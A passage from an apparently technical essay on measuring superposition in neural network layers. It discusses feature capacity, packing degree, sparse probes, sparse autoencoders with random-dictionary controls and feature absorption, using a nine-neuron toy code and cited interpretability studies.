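Summary scores can also miss a neuron's other uses. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles caused less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the comparison texts to lower the score.

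The highest-scoring examples can also suggest a meaning where there is none. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produces for whole sentences. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences, which were either the highest-scoring on a single coordinate, the highest-scoring along a random direction, or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. One coordinate seemed to represent questions about song meanings in one dataset, historical events in another, and people taking objects out of pockets and bags in a third.

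Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common. This result applies less directly to MLP neurons, because it concerns the coordinates of a residual stream, which have no special reason to match features. The neurons of a TopK layer should therefore have clearer labels than random directions in the same layer. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared their TopK neurons with neurons in dense models.

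### Feature capacity

If the feature directions are known, we can test for overlap more directly by measuring feature capacity, as Kong and colleagues did in their split networks. A feature's capacity is the squared dot product of its direction with itself, divided by the sum of its direction's squared dot products with all the feature directions, including itself.

In the nine-neuron code, each feature's direction has three ones and six zeros, so its squared overlap with itself is $3^2 = 9$. It shares one neuron with each of nine other directions and none with the remaining two. Each feature's capacity is therefore $9/(9+9) = 1/2$, and the total for all 12 features is 6.

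The features' total capacity can't exceed the rank of the matrix of directions, which is 9 here. In a 12-dimensional space with one axis for each feature, the neurons preserve only nine dimensions. If we project a unit vector along each axis onto those nine dimensions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to nine, and a feature's capacity can't exceed the squared length of its own projection. In this code, each squared length is three quarters.

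So a large total capacity doesn't mean that a layer holds many features. Nine features with a neuron each have a total of 9, while the 12 that share neurons have a total of only 6. A feature's capacity doesn't show whether a decoder can read it. Two features with identical directions also have a capacity of 1/2 each, but no decoder can tell them apart.

The value also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. If they subtract the layer's average activation from every neuron, as layer normalisation does, lines that cross become perpendicular directions. The three lines in each parallel group, such as the three rows, point 120 degrees apart in a plane of their own. Each capacity rises to 2/3 and the total rises to 8, the maximum, because the subtraction removes one dimension.

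### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues propose measuring a layer's packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder of a stated kind can recover within a stated error, divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means that the decoder can recover more features than the layer has neurons. A layer in which every feature has its own neuron has a packing degree of zero, because the measure counts only overlapping features.

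For the nine-neuron code, suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$, and activations add up when features share a neuron. The share of each feature's variance that a decoder recovers, $R^2$, is:

| $p$ | Threshold of three active neurons | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.801 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.419 | 0.75 |

If the decoder may leave up to 5% of the variance unexplained, the threshold readout gives a packing degree of $12/9 \approx 1.33$ at $p = 0.01$ and zero at $p = 0.05$ or above. The linear readout gives zero at every $p$, but would give 1.33 if the limit were 25%.

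### Probes that use several neurons

Measuring feature capacity or packing degree requires knowing the features. In a trained network, researchers have to guess the features or find them. Gurnee and colleagues guessed more than 100 features and trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to at most $k$ neurons, to detect them in seven language models.

The nine-neuron code illustrates how such a probe would perform. When only one feature is present at a time, a probe that uses a single neuron to detect the top-row feature is right only a quarter of the times it reports the feature, because that neuron also fires for three others. A probe that uses two of the row's neurons is right every time, because any two neurons share only one line. When two features can be present, the probe needs all three neurons.

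Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of improvement with compound words. Three neurons in one layer fired for "social security" and mostly stayed quiet when either word appeared without the other. Each also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. They found similar neurons for all 21 compound words they tested and considered this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

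This does not show more features than neurons, because twenty-one compound words are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues plausibly infer that there are many more such features, since language contains so many phrases, but they did not list and recover them. They did find indirect evidence in early layers, where neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simple model of shared phrase detectors predicts.

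The other difficulty, as they point out, is composition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three single-meaning neurons for alive, female and soccer. A probe with one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, just as with a shared code. The six neurons for animals and adjectives in the earlier TopK discussion would produce the same pattern. Even random networks make many combinations readable, so a successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the combination.

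### Dictionaries with more units than neurons

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that nobody has named. If it has at least 12 units, it can in principle learn all 12 directions of the nine-neuron code. Low reconstruction error is evidence of superposition only if few units are active, because nine units that copy the neurons also reconstruct everything perfectly. When two features are present, five or six neurons are active, but an autoencoder that has learned the 12 directions needs only two active units.

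An autoencoder can misread features even if it has learned all their directions correctly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse simple autoencoders without biases or a sparsity penalty. They prove that when the shared directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, reading each feature along its own direction and applying a ReLU minimises the reconstruction error. The nine-neuron code has this form after the average is removed. When one row and one column are active, the autoencoder recovers both at full strength. It recovers two active rows at only half strength, because each cancels half of the other, and if all three rows are active it recovers none of them. The threshold readout reads two rows correctly, so the two-row failure comes from the autoencoder and not from the code.

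Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only for features so sparse that two are almost never present together. Their proof also assumes that directions never overlap positively, which is false for the raw activations of the nine-neuron code.

The type of autoencoder also matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each input. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. A variant that lets the number of active units differ between inputs recovered only three features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. If a dictionary finds no shared features in a sparse network, it may have missed them.

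### Random dictionaries as a control

Korznikov and colleagues used three controls to test whether good scores require learned features at all. One was the autoencoder described earlier, whose directions had to stay near a random start, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In the second, the directions were completely random. In the third, the encoder weights that decide when each unit fires were random. With about 160 active units, the results were:

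| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept accuracy, one unit | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept accuracy measures how well the best unit predicts a property such as the language of a text. Random guessing scores 0.5. With 73,728 units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The editing score measures whether changing some units can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

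The fully random baselines explain much less variance than trained autoencoders and are worse at editing, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in describing them as a match. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

The version that stays near its random starting point still has room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that figure to about 0.3, only lowered concept accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and comparing them on each measure separately.

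### Clean units that hide merged features

A dictionary can also look clean because it has merged features, a problem that Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "animal" and a perpendicular one for "lion". A text about a lion contains both features, so a correct dictionary needs two active units. If the lion unit instead points along the sum of the two directions, the animal unit can stay inactive for lions. The reconstruction is equally good with one active unit instead of two, so training for sparsity favours merging.

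Both units now seem to have clear meanings, but the animal unit stays silent on lions, an exception missing from its label. A test on random texts where the unit is silent will rarely include a lion, so it will rarely reveal the exception. The learned directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.71, although the model's own directions do not. Absorption can therefore both hide a feature and create false evidence of superposition.

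A neuron labelled "animal" in a TopK layer may not activate for some animals. Finding these exceptions would require testing the neuron on many specific animals.

### Counting features by their entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn an autoencoder's activity into a single estimate of how many features a layer holds. If $p_i$ is unit $i$'s share of the total activation over a large sample, the number of effective features is

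$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means that features share neurons. For the nine-neuron code with a perfect dictionary and 12 equally active features, $F$ is 12 and the ratio is 1.33. If one feature instead accounts for half of the activity and the other 11 share the rest equally, $F$ drops to 6.6 and the ratio to 0.74. The measure then no longer indicates superposition, even though the directions are the same and every feature is as readable as before.

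The measure works well in some controlled cases. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with 20 features and five neurons, and found that estimates from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with estimates from the true weights. When the researchers compressed networks that reverse or sort sequences, the ratio rose to about 1 and stayed there while performance collapsed. We would expect this if those tasks prevent superposition because their features are rarely absent.

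The absolute feature count depends heavily on the autoencoder. On a small logical task, the count kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty on activations was 0.01, because the autoencoder split features into ever finer pieces. The count levelled off at a penalty of 0.1, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for an early MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M. They describe the larger figure as 20 times the number of neurons, but they divide by the 512 coordinates of the layer's output instead of its 2,048 neurons. The correct ratio is about five, or about three for the smaller figure. They recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings. Even then, comparing a sparse model with a dense one would need care, because the two usually differ in width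 and in how active their neurons are.

### A protocol for sparse layers

For a TopK or weight-sparse model, a researcher could combine these tests, starting by fitting a dictionary with more units than neurons to the neuron activations. Fitting it to the layer's output wouldn't show whether the neurons are in superposition, because the output directions of 8,192 neurons writing to 256 dimensions overlap whatever the neurons represent.

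In a TopK layer with eight active neurons, the neurons already form a perfect dictionary with eight active units, so a wider dictionary would have to reconstruct the activations with fewer, perhaps two to four, and do so better than the random baselines. Most units should point along single neurons if every neuron has its own feature. If features use blocks of neurons, many units should combine several neurons, and each neuron should appear in several units. Korznikov and colleagues did not run this test on their Sparse Transformer. They treated the neurons as the correct answer, so their dictionaries had exactly 8,192 units, and they fitted the dictionaries to the layer's output.

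The next step is to compare each set of neurons with its best single member. If the set shares a code for the feature, it should predict the feature on new texts much better than that neuron does. The test needs texts in which only part of the set fires, because a shared code and a single neuron differ most there. Korznikov and colleagues tested labels only for single neurons.

A shuffled control shows how many sets would turn up by chance. The shuffle repeatedly picks two tokens and two neurons, where each neuron is active on a different one of the tokens, and moves each neuron's activation to the other token. This scrambles which neurons fire together but preserves how often each neuron fires and how many fire on each token. If all 8,192 neurons fired equally often and independently, any given pair would fire together on only about eight of ten million tokens. A dictionary fitted to the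 shuffled activations should find far fewer sets than one fitted to the real ones. Korznikov and colleagues used a shuffled comparison for the weights of the dense layer that imitated their sparse one, but not for groups of neurons in the sparse layer.

Beating this control is still not enough, because neurons for separate features also fire together when the features do. Interventions can separate the two cases if later layers read a shared code with a threshold:

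| Intervention | Shared code with a threshold | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| switch on one neuron of the set | almost no effect | that neuron's own effect |
| switch on the whole set | the feature's full effect | roughly the sum of the separate effects |
| switch off one neuron | the whole feature disappears | only that neuron's feature disappears |

Other parts of the network are nonlinear too, so separate effects won't add up exactly, and the comparison should include random sets of the same size with similar firing rates. Moving activations between sets, as in the transplant test on the 50-neuron network, would show whether the choice of neurons carries the information. Stochastic ablation of the other neurons would show whether the effect depends on them. In a TopK layer, the changes have to come after the TopK step, or switching on new neurons would push out others. This test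 can miss codes that later layers read by averaging, because each neuron in such a code has a partial effect of its own.

Korznikov and colleagues changed a single hunger neuron and removed whole circuits for particular predictions, but they did not intervene on sets of neurons that might together represent one feature.

The last step is to count the sets that pass. Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 active units and 80 of 400 randomly chosen ones pass every test. This suggests about 13,000 shared features (95% interval roughly 10,500 to 15,700), more than the 8,192 neurons. The estimate would have to exclude duplicates and be corrected for the share of control sets that also pass. The packing degree also requires that one decoder recover the features when several are present.

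For weight-sparse models, the controls should also include the untrained sparse network suggested earlier. Gao and colleagues, Drori, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have published tests of circuits, individual channels and single weights. In these tests they used interventions but did not search for overlapping sets of neurons that each act as one feature.
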